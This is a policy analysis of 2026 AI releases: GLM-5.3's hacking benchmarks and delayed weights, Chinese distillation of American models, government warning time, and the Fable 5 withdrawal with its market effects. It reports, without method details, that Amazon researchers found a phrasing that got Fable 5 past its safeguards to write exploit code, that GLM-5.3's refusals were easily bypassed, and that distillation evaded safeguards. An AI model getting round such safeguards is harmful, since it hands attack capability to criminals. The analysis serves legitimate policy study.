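On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would release the weights in about two weeks, after assessing the model's security and strengthening its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety publicly as its reason for delaying weights. Moonshot had held back K3's weights a month earlier, but evidently didn't cite safety.

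Z.ai had good reason to be careful. It reported these results, with Mythos 5 for comparison:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed out of 869, two-hour limit) | 29 | 105 | 181 |

The biggest gains were in writing attacks, the skill criminals would find most useful. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to organisations it had vetted, while Z.ai was about to give away a model that was better than Mythos 5 at one half of the job and perhaps two-thirds as good at the other.

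Z.ai was only partly surprised by this. According to Axios, the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The DeepLearning.AI article says the model's skill at building attacks then grew well beyond what the designers had intended. A model that gets better at finding flaws and at long programming tasks is likely to get better at exploiting flaws too, so other developers could easily have the same experience.

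Z.ai planned to let selected security partners evaluate the model first, then widen access, and publish the weights last. It presented the launch as a way to help defenders. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel.

The model was on sale despite the delay. Lambert noted on launch day that customers of Z.ai's programming subscription, which started at $18 a month, could already use it. Wired described a limited release to trusted partners, but the stricter limits seem to have applied to the most sensitive hacking functions, which Z.ai reserved for verified users.

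Cornelißen wrote on 29 August, in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), that the weights had been released the day before, exactly two weeks after the launch. The technical write-up by noze gives 25 August. The later date seems more likely because Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of open-weight models, also posted its copies on 28 August.

### Who tested GLM-5.3 before its weights came out?

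The named security testers were Chinese. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They had worked with Z.ai by the time of the launch. It is unclear whether they are the same partners who evaluated the model afterwards. They reportedly found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, which is good evidence of what the model could do but does not show how well its safeguards would stop a criminal.

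Some Western companies also used GLM-5.3 before they could download it. Engineers at Vercel, an American web-hosting company, tried it for finding bugs, and its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, expected the model to help defenders because it was cheap. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured its general ability. Another evaluator, Proximal, had scored its programming by launch day.

No Western government has said it had access in those two weeks, and Z.ai did not name one among its partners. CAISI did not publish its assessment until September, but it may have started testing during the delay, since anyone with a subscription could use the model.

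A subscription would have been a poor substitute for the access that OpenAI or Anthropic gives CAISI. Z.ai screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, so testers might have measured the filters instead of the model. To get around the filters, a government could have applied to become a verified user, but it would have had to tell a Chinese company who it was and what it wanted to test.

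### What Z.ai changed

At launch, Z.ai described three layers of protection: software that screened requests, software that monitored the model as it worked, and training that taught the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training goes with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once it released them.

It is unclear whether Z.ai improved the refusals during the delay. The model card lists no safety changes, and Cornelißen concluded that outsiders could not judge what the two weeks had achieved. Fasano and colleagues found the released safeguards easy to bypass, but nobody has published the same tests on the launch version, which may have been worse.

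Z.ai evidently did not remove the hacking ability, since the model card gives the same scores on all three hacking tests as the launch announcement. Z.ai could have copied the scores without rerunning the tests, but the Japanese institute's corrected ExploitBench result supports them. Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro, reducing its attack-writing skill before publishing the weights.

The clearest change was to the licence. GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 has a new one. A company that sells access to AI models, and has more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months together with its affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause might make a few very large cloud companies more careful, but it does not apply to small hosting companies, and criminals would ignore it. It also gives Z.ai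 some power over its biggest potential competitors.

### How far can governments rely on a delay?

A staged release, in which a model launches before its weights are published, can serve as notice even if the developer never contacts a government. Officials learn that the model exists, roughly what it can do and when the weights are due. The British and American institutes tested K3 before its weights came out. They had no comparable chance with R1, K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, because the weights for those models were available on the day of the public launch.

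The change is recent. K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro launched between July and October 2026 and came from only two developers, neither of them DeepSeek.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep selling access to a model before they release its weights. Until the weights are out, nobody else can host the model, so customers who want it have to pay the company that made it. This motive may well be more dependable than concern for safety, and it applies even to a developer that has no interest in helping governments. But it could disappear quickly, because a company that expects a rival to publish a better model next week has good reason to release its own weights first.

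Competition also limits what one careful developer can achieve. In Z.ai's own tests, an updated version of DeepSeek V4 scored 83.3% on CyberGym, about a point below GLM-5.3. Lambert argued that another model would spread these skills if GLM-5.3 did not.

Z.ai promised to publish the weights once the "necessary safety evaluations" were complete, but it had already said that this would take about two weeks. It did not say which test results, if any, would make it wait longer or keep the weights private. If a government had found something alarming on the tenth day of the delay, it could have told Z.ai or warned the public, but Z.ai would still have been free to publish on schedule.

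## Is notice from a few developers still useful warning?

Outside developers rarely give governments a firm date to prepare for, but the American companies that give notice may provide some of the missing warning. If those companies usually reach a new capability first and Chinese developers match it months later, officials who test the American model before release learn of the capability early and can prepare for it before anyone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

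UK AISI made a version of this argument in its July 2026 study of hacking. It called the gap between closed and open-weight models a "preparation time", when defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

### Adding up the warning time

Warning time is the time between a government learning of a capability and that capability becoming available to anyone. A closed model doesn't count as available to anyone here, because its customers get it with safeguards and monitoring. The clock stops when an equally capable model's weights are public, so

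$$\text{warning time} = \text{notice period} + \text{capability lag}$$

The table shows this calculation for an American developer that gives a government its model 30 days before release. It counts a month as 30 days and is meant as an illustration, not a forecast.

| When an equally capable open-weight model appears | Warning with notice | Warning without notice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months after the American release | 270 days | 240 days |
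| 4 months after | 150 days | 120 days |
| The same day | 30 days | None |
| 15 days before | 15 days | None |
| 30 days before, or earlier | None | None |

If American developers lead by four or eight months, most of the warning comes from that lead. Officials could buy access to the American model on release day, start testing it then and still have months to prepare. Advance notice makes up only a fifth of the warning time with a four-month lead and a ninth with an eight-month lead, but all of it if the two models come out together.

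The calculation may overstate how much warning governments would get. It uses the full 30 days, the maximum under the US framework, and assumes officials know what a model can do on the day they receive it. CAISI took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2. If testing took that long, the 30 days in the same-day case would shrink to nine. The calculation also assumes that testers find the capability at all, and that future lags will be similar to past ones.

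The table leaves out staged release, which helps governments a little. If a Chinese developer reached a capability first but withheld the weights for 12 days, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, officials would have those 12 days even in the case shown in the last row.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. The weights of K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well at hacking UK AISI's simulated networks, came out about five months later. A government that had received Mythos 5 30 days before its release would have had about six months' warning of a model with K3.1 Pro's hacking ability whose weights were available.

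### Why outside developers tend to follow

A past lag is useful for planning only if there is a reason for it to continue. One reason is that leading companies reveal a lot about their methods, sometimes just by releasing a product. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but anyone who used o1-preview could see that a model got much better at maths by reasoning at length before answering. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model about ten weeks later, though it may already have been working on the idea.

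Developers in both countries also use much of the same equipment. Chinese companies still rely mostly on Nvidia chips or similar hardware, and smuggle some of it, according to the former State Department official who wrote in Just Security. The software overlaps too. To show how good K3's compiler was, Moonshot compared it with OpenAI's Triton and Meta's torch.compile. Sharing these tools helps Chinese developers keep up, but they are short of chips, which makes it harder for them to get ahead.

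Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the most direct way to follow a leading developer. In the reinforcement learning behind R1, a model learns nothing from questions it never answers correctly. Distillation avoids this problem by giving the model a stronger model's worked solutions to imitate.

A developer can't distil a model until it can send questions to the model or buy answers that someone else has collected, but it can then move fast. According to Anthropic's account in Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions*, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was already distilling Claude when Anthropic released a new version, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

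Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, usually doesn't transfer all of the original's abilities. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said in an April 2026 memorandum that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of the American models they distilled, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But a developer can train the distilled model further with reinforcement learning, and the result may outperform the original at some tasks.

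Distillation could also spread dangerous skills that the developer did not set out to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distilling a frontier model could help another model gain biological or hacking abilities, even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. The original model's safeguards did not carry over.

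### How much distillation has there been?

The accusations go back at least to R1. In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to another article in Just Security. After R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

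American companies published much more in February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting a combined 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, partly because request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that year, and Toner (2026) cited all three American companies in Senate testimony in April.

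Anthropic reported larger numbers in September:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor measure of who was distilling most intensively. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged roughly 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with Moonshot's 250,000.

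The Z.ai case bears on warning time because it concerns hacking. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect hacking solutions from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to another American company's top model and used Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Z.ai had publicly said that GLM-5.3 became skilled at finding flaws by practising in controlled environments. Both accounts could be true, since a developer can train a model on copied solutions and then let it practise.

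Anthropic competes with all these companies, and outsiders cannot easily check how it identified them. But the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA reached a similar conclusion in a joint advisory on 8 September. The advisory accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the "core" of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. It said Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the advisory also named the models each company had targeted. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records, in which case their conclusion is not entirely independent evidence.

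The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes published Chinese papers on distilling the reasoning of frontier models, including some on avoiding detection. These papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers want to do this, but they don't show how Kimi or Qwen was trained.

The evidence that several Chinese developers distilled American models on a large scale is strong, but the evidence on how much they gained is much weaker. Counts of exchanges don't distinguish a long solution to a difficult problem from a request to tidy up some text. DeepSeek's experiments with R1-Zero also suggest that a model can acquire a lot of reasoning ability without copied solutions.

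Anthropic found another practice that could distort estimates of the lag. Over ten days, Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's own. Anyone judging Kimi by those answers would have been judging Claude. 林 (2026) raised this problem in a Taiwanese news report, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Testing downloaded weights avoids the problem. The British and American institutes tested K3 before they could download it, but its hacking scores were so far below those of the leading American models that Claude is unlikely to have written many of the answers.

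### The dispute over Kimi K3

Six days after K3 came out, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The treasury secretary and other senior officials made similar claims. However, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Chinese developers had distilled his own company's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

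A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, answered that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". Other critics complained that the White House had offered no evidence, and argued that copying a model's output was not intellectual property theft anyway (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Whether such copying is theft matters for sanctions but does not affect the lag.

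Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable, because training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes much longer than two weeks. It is a weaker argument against the idea that Moonshot used Fable's answers near the end of training, since DeepSeek needed less than 12 days of computing to turn V3 into a reasoning model. Xian also counted from the day Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5, but the model had first come out earlier.

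China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation on 27 July and described distillation as common in both countries (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The American agencies repeated the charge in September, listing Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled for its K2 and K3 models.

Anthropic claimed less in its own report, published two days after the agencies' advisory. It tied Moonshot mainly to the Opus models and did not say that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to train K3. Moonshot declined to comment on the report when Bloomberg asked, as 林 noted. So there is good evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude, but the public evidence that Fable 5 contributed much to K3 is weak.

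Knowing which models Moonshot drew on for K3 would help officials estimate how much time they have. If Moonshot got a large part of K3's ability from Fable 5, it used a new American model to build a competitor within weeks. If it relied on older Opus models, the process took months.

### What would break the pattern?

American companies might lengthen the lag by making distillation harder. They have added defences, but a company that sells easy access to millions of people will struggle to keep out a determined competitor using false names. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's plan would worry Chinese developers much.

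Keeping the strongest models off the market would be a more effective defence. Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public. Yet K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks. Moonshot could have learned from other American models or developed the capability independently, but it apparently did not need access to Mythos 5 to catch up.

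If American companies managed to block distillation, Chinese developers would have to rely more on their own methods. They might fall further behind on average but become harder to predict, because American models would be a worse guide to what they would build next.

The pattern could also break if American developers paused or slowed their work, since Chinese developers could then catch up at their existing pace. It could also break if Chinese developers used their own models to speed up research, which Clark thought K3's compiler and chip design hinted at.

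### When the warning fails

A single estimate of the lag can be badly wrong for the particular skill a government is worried about. Two days after K3's launch, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had narrowed a gap of six to eight months to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI found K3 significantly below the leading models on hacking. Fedasiuk was writing about general ability, so both assessments could be right.

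Even within hacking, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks. Adding 30 days' notice gives about five months' warning for short tasks and almost eight for long attacks. Warning time is hardest to estimate for biological weapons, because governments' published assessments barely measure the relevant skills.

Testing o1 gave British and American officials early notice of what a reasoning model could do, but not of how cheaply another developer could build one or how easily the capability could spread. DeepSeek then published a cheap training method along with R1's weights. It also used R1's answers to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and it allowed other developers to distil R1 in the same way.

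DeepSeek's model was still less capable than OpenAI's, and DeepSeek was first only in publishing how to train such a model. A Chinese developer that invented a better training method could also reach a new capability first. American companies would then be catching up, and the notice they gave governments would cover a capability that was already public.

Notice also comes too late if a company keeps a strong model to itself. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 counts back from a planned release, so it never starts for such a model. The developer can still ask for an assessment.

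Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, uses it internally, shows it to officials at the start of June and releases it at the start of July. If a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model at the start of November, officials have had five months' warning of a capability that has existed for ten. If the Chinese developer publishes in May instead, officials have had no warning, even though the American company has had an equally capable model since January. Requiring companies to notify officials when they finish training would remove this delay, but the order doesn't require that, and neither do the CAISI agreements as NIST publicly describes them.

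A long warning is also of little use if nobody acts on it. Before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI briefed senior American officials and gave a roughly correct forecast of when competitors would catch up. That was close to the best warning governments could expect under this argument, but it had no visible effect on how Washington reacted to R1. The account comes from OpenAI itself, but it is the closest there is to a real test of the argument.

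UK AISI pointed to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. How much warning they need depends on how long that work takes. A hospital that needs three months to replace an old computer system could finish with 150 days' warning but not with 30.

### Does partial notice create false assurance?

Officials who regularly examine the best American models may come to believe they have seen everything that matters. This could leave them worse prepared than officials who know they are missing something.

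Clark made a broader version of this objection about K3, arguing that open weights undermine policies built on controlling a few companies. Clark was not writing about notice, but a notice arrangement has the same weakness because it gives warning only of releases by the companies that take part.

The former State Department official complained in Just Security that the international AI policy community had closely examined American models while giving China "a free pass". Companies' cooperation may be part of the reason. Testers have limited time, and it is easier to study a model that a company hands over, with engineers available to help, than one that appears without warning. The official proposed testing Chinese models routinely and publishing the results, which governments can do without giving up their agreements with American companies.

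Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, is more hopeful about partial coverage. Clark reported that he proposed an American standards body that would review frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, and the rules could become formal once the tests proved effective. Hassabis described the American effort as a starting point for shared international standards. That is a reasonable case for starting before every country joins, but it doesn't address the Chinese models released in the meantime.

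Notice from American companies also helps governments judge models released without notice. UK AISI and CAISI had results from the leading American models to compare K3 with, so they could say that it was well behind on hacking. Otherwise, officials would have had to rely on Moonshot's benchmarks and on headlines that called K3 equal to the best American models.

Clear cases of notice misleading a government are hard to find. When R1 came out, the US had agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and many people in Washington thought the country was far ahead. But they could have believed that without any agreements, and nobody has shown that access to American models made them more confident.

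Notice from a few developers is most likely to mislead officials when tests find nothing. If an American model is good at designing attacks, officials learn that the capability exists and that other developers will probably reach it. If none of the American models can do it, officials learn only about those models. A minister who hears only that the latest American model passed its tests could easily miss that distinction.

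## Does giving notice put cooperating developers at a disadvantage?

Advance notice gives governments some warning but puts the American companies that provide it at a disadvantage. A developer that submits a model before release may have to delay the launch while officials test it. Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model also creates another opportunity for theft, and the developer can't know in advance what officials will ask for. A developer that gives no notice avoids these problems. It can release a model as soon as it is ready and sell to customers who might have bought the American one. Both American arrangements are voluntary, so a company that loses enough business this way could stop taking part.

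The events of June 2026 offer only weak support for the idea that giving notice puts cooperating developers at a disadvantage. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day later. But the withdrawal had little to do with notice, and there is little evidence that Anthropic lost many customers because of it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

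Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the version on general sale, has stricter safeguards. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and, for GLM-5.2, from Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | Anthropic receives the order and disables both models |
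| 13 June | Z.ai announces GLM-5.2 and offers it to subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Some accounts give dates that differ by a few days. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts GLM-5.2's release one day after the withdrawal. Subscribers did get access that day, but the weights came out three days later. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, dates Fable 5's return to 3 July, but Anthropic's update gives 1 July.

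The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and was then unavailable for 19.

Z.ai used this to promote GLM-5.2. Its founder, Jie Tang, called the restriction "deeply regrettable" and said that nobody should be able to revoke access to frontier AI. Z.ai set the subscriber launch for 5:21, the time Anthropic had received the order, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). That evening, though, customers could use GLM-5.2 only on Z.ai's service, which the company could also have switched off.

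Z.ai could not have built GLM-5.2 in a day, so the withdrawal can have brought the launch forward only a little.

### Did notice cause the withdrawal?

Anthropic worked with the US government and UK AISI for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The US government ordered the suspension after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

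The government used its export-control powers, so an American developer that had given officials no notice could have received the same order. Giving notice did not protect Anthropic, and that might discourage other companies from giving it. But if testers had found Amazon's technique before the launch, Anthropic could have fixed the problem before anyone was relying on the model.

The treatment of American and Chinese developers was uneven. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the finding look minor. If its report was right, the US government had taken an American model off the market for a capability that a Chinese model also had.

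The episode also affected users after the withdrawal ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Testing before release could likewise make a product less convenient if the developer tightens its safeguards in response to officials' findings.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fits the objection better. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the government "picking winners and losers". Officials need to know about a model before its general release to make such a request, so the restriction is a plausible disadvantage of giving notice. It doesn't seem to have done OpenAI lasting damage.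 By late August, GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI, according to figures from the payments company Ramp.

### Did customers move to Chinese models?

Usage of Chinese models on OpenRouter more than doubled between the end of May and the last week of June, when it reached 25 trillion tokens. These figures come from KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, a republished Nikkei Asia report, which attributes the rise to high American prices and fear of another sudden withdrawal. The token count covers all OpenRouter users, not just American companies.

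*Quantitative Analysis* gives weekly shares of OpenRouter's traffic. The table groups some of the companies together:

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

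The study concludes that Z.ai mainly took the share that Anthropic lost. But the four other Chinese companies lost 8.5 percentage points between the second week and the fourth, while Anthropic lost only 3.1. Many of GLM-5.2's new users could have come from other cheap Chinese models.

Anthropic's loss also looks smaller when compared with the week before Fable 5 came out. Its traffic on OpenRouter rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week to 5.6 trillion in the last, even with its best model switched off. That was slower than the growth in OpenRouter's total traffic, which rose from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion.

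The zeros for Z.ai are slightly too low. In the same study, the older GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be nearly 2% of the total, so Z.ai probably gained closer to five percentage points than seven.

American companies had begun moving to Chinese models months before the withdrawal. Quartz (2026), summarising a CNBC report, said these models had processed more than 30% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, peaking at 46%. Their share had been 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that it had reached a record 58% by mid-July.

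That last jump is the best evidence in the usage data that the withdrawal mattered. But the share was still at a record two weeks after Fable 5 came back, so either the customers who left chose to stay away or something else was attracting them. The estimates also conflict. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites 63% for the first week of July, which is hard to reconcile with CNBC's peak of 46% unless the two counted differently.

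### Tokens and money

Counting tokens exaggerates the commercial importance of cheap models. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the top American ones. Suppose that Chinese models handle 60% of a group of customers' tokens at a fifth of the American price. Their share of the money is then

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 1} \approx 23\%$$

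At a tenth of the price, their share of spending falls to 13%.

Ramp's figures, which measure what businesses pay for, show a much smaller shift than OpenRouter's. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported that Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points in July to 43.5%, the largest gain of any company. OpenAI's rose slightly to 39.7%. Among businesses that buy AI, 6.1% paid for platforms offering open models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's economist wrote that open models had not yet noticeably reduced direct spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

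Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and a company that downloads a model to run on its own machines might not show up as paying for it. Even so, if many customers had left Anthropic in June, the July data should show some sign of it.

Anthropic's accounts are harder to interpret. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, but growth slowed from about 144% to 47% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The withdrawal came at the end of the second quarter, when growth was fastest, but any customers who left in June and stayed away would have reduced third-quarter sales.

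Other explanations fit the slowdown at least as well. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes it mainly to unpopular Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI and customers' objections to Fable 5's data rules. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

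Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the June order could damage its reputation and that similar orders might follow (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that stricter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places move faster (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026). A prospectus has to list possible risks, so these warnings are weak evidence that customers actually left.

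### Is price the better explanation?

The differences in price are very large. These are the list prices that Tom's Hardware gave in June, per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |

Fable 5 did better than GLM-5.2 on one set of office tasks, but it cost an average of $31 per task, compared with $2.40 for GLM-5.2. List prices can be misleading because some models need more tokens to finish a job. *Quantitative Analysis* found that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5, which would cancel out much of a lower price per token.

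Companies that explained why they switched mostly cited cost. Coinbase said that moving work to GLM and Kimi, among other measures, had cut its AI spending nearly in half. The startup Lindy moved all its Claude requests to DeepSeek in June, and its chief executive said its costs fell quickly. Thomson Reuters replaced Claude for some document review with a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, arguing that companies don't always need the largest and most expensive models. None is reported to have cited the withdrawal, though executives may prefer to talk about savings than about doubts over a supplier.

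Fable 5 was a minor product for most of Anthropic's business customers even after it returned. It made up 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent with the company, according to Nolan. Most of the work that moved to cheaper models had probably never run on Fable 5.

Price is only part of the explanation. GLM-5.2 was good enough to replace American models for many programming jobs, and Interconnects argued that its arrival during the withdrawal gave it time to take the cheaper end of the market. Companies abroad had a particular reason to worry because the order was aimed at foreign nationals, and Fortune (2026) warned at the time that they might turn to models built in their own countries. But these are effects of losing access, and a company can give notice without its customers losing access.

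### The argument over exempting open models

The White House framework of August 2026 revived the objection because officials first described it as exempting open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the best open models are very often Chinese. He thought the administration seemed less worried about Chinese competition than about a few closed American companies dominating the market. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, said the exemption could give Chinese companies a "boost".

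Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. It is a way for companies to cooperate with the government before release, and he considered limits on the use of Chinese models a separate issue. Another person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies take part to stay on good terms with the government, and that Chinese developers don't care about doing so.

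Hoefer has the better argument about how the exemption affects Chinese developers. The framework is voluntary, so if the White House removed the exemption, Moonshot and Z.ai could go on releasing models as before. The pressure to submit would fall on American developers of open models. That could widen the Chinese advantage in open models, which is the opposite of what the critics want.

The critics have a stronger case about closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic may face a review that their open competitors don't, and the exemption makes that difference official. How much this matters depends on how long the review delays a launch and whether customers value the result.

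### Why smaller American developers complain

Many smaller American companies have almost the opposite fear, that they will be left out. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that smaller and open-model developers worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Some companies that work with open models did not know whether they could submit one, or what would happen if they did.

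If these companies are right, the exemption hurts open developers and helps large closed ones. Chan and Venkatasubramanian expected it to help open developers. Both effects could occur at once. A bank might prefer a model that the government has tested, while a startup might choose the cheapest one that works.

Cooperation is also easier for a large company. After the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work beside government testers, set up joint research teams and provide computing power for the government's tests. A company with a few dozen engineers could hardly match that. If officials came to expect such help, giving notice would take up a larger share of a small developer's staff and computing power, whatever happened in China.

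### How much could 30 days cost?

Supporters of notice can reply that 30 days is short compared with a lead of several months. If a Chinese developer takes eight months to match an American model, a 30-day delay uses up an eighth of the lead, and if it takes four months, the delay uses up a quarter. This reply gets weaker as the gap closes. The shortest estimate of the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days, and a 30-day delay would use up nearly a third of that.

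These fractions assume that the review adds a full 30 days. But American companies already spend time testing a finished model before they sell it, and officials can review it during the same weeks, as they did with Fable 5. The delay would then be close to zero unless the officials found a problem.

Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic. If it made up the same share of Anthropic's $17 billion in third-quarter revenue, it brought in about $650 million a month. A month's delay would cost less than that, because many customers would buy an older Claude model in the meantime. The loss would still be serious, but small compared with Anthropic's monthly revenue of more than $5 billion. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could be quite different, because Ramp's customers may not be typical.

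The framework limits employees' access to a submitted model, which Nolan took to mean that a company might not be able to use its own model freely while officials test it. For a developer that relies on its best model to write code and run research, losing access for a month could do more harm than lost sales. It is unclear whether the limits apply to every copy of the model or only to the one under review.

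Notice might also bring in business. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that giving the US government early access can help a company win contracts and keep competitors out. Anthropic used its testing this way when it told customers that CAISI had found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

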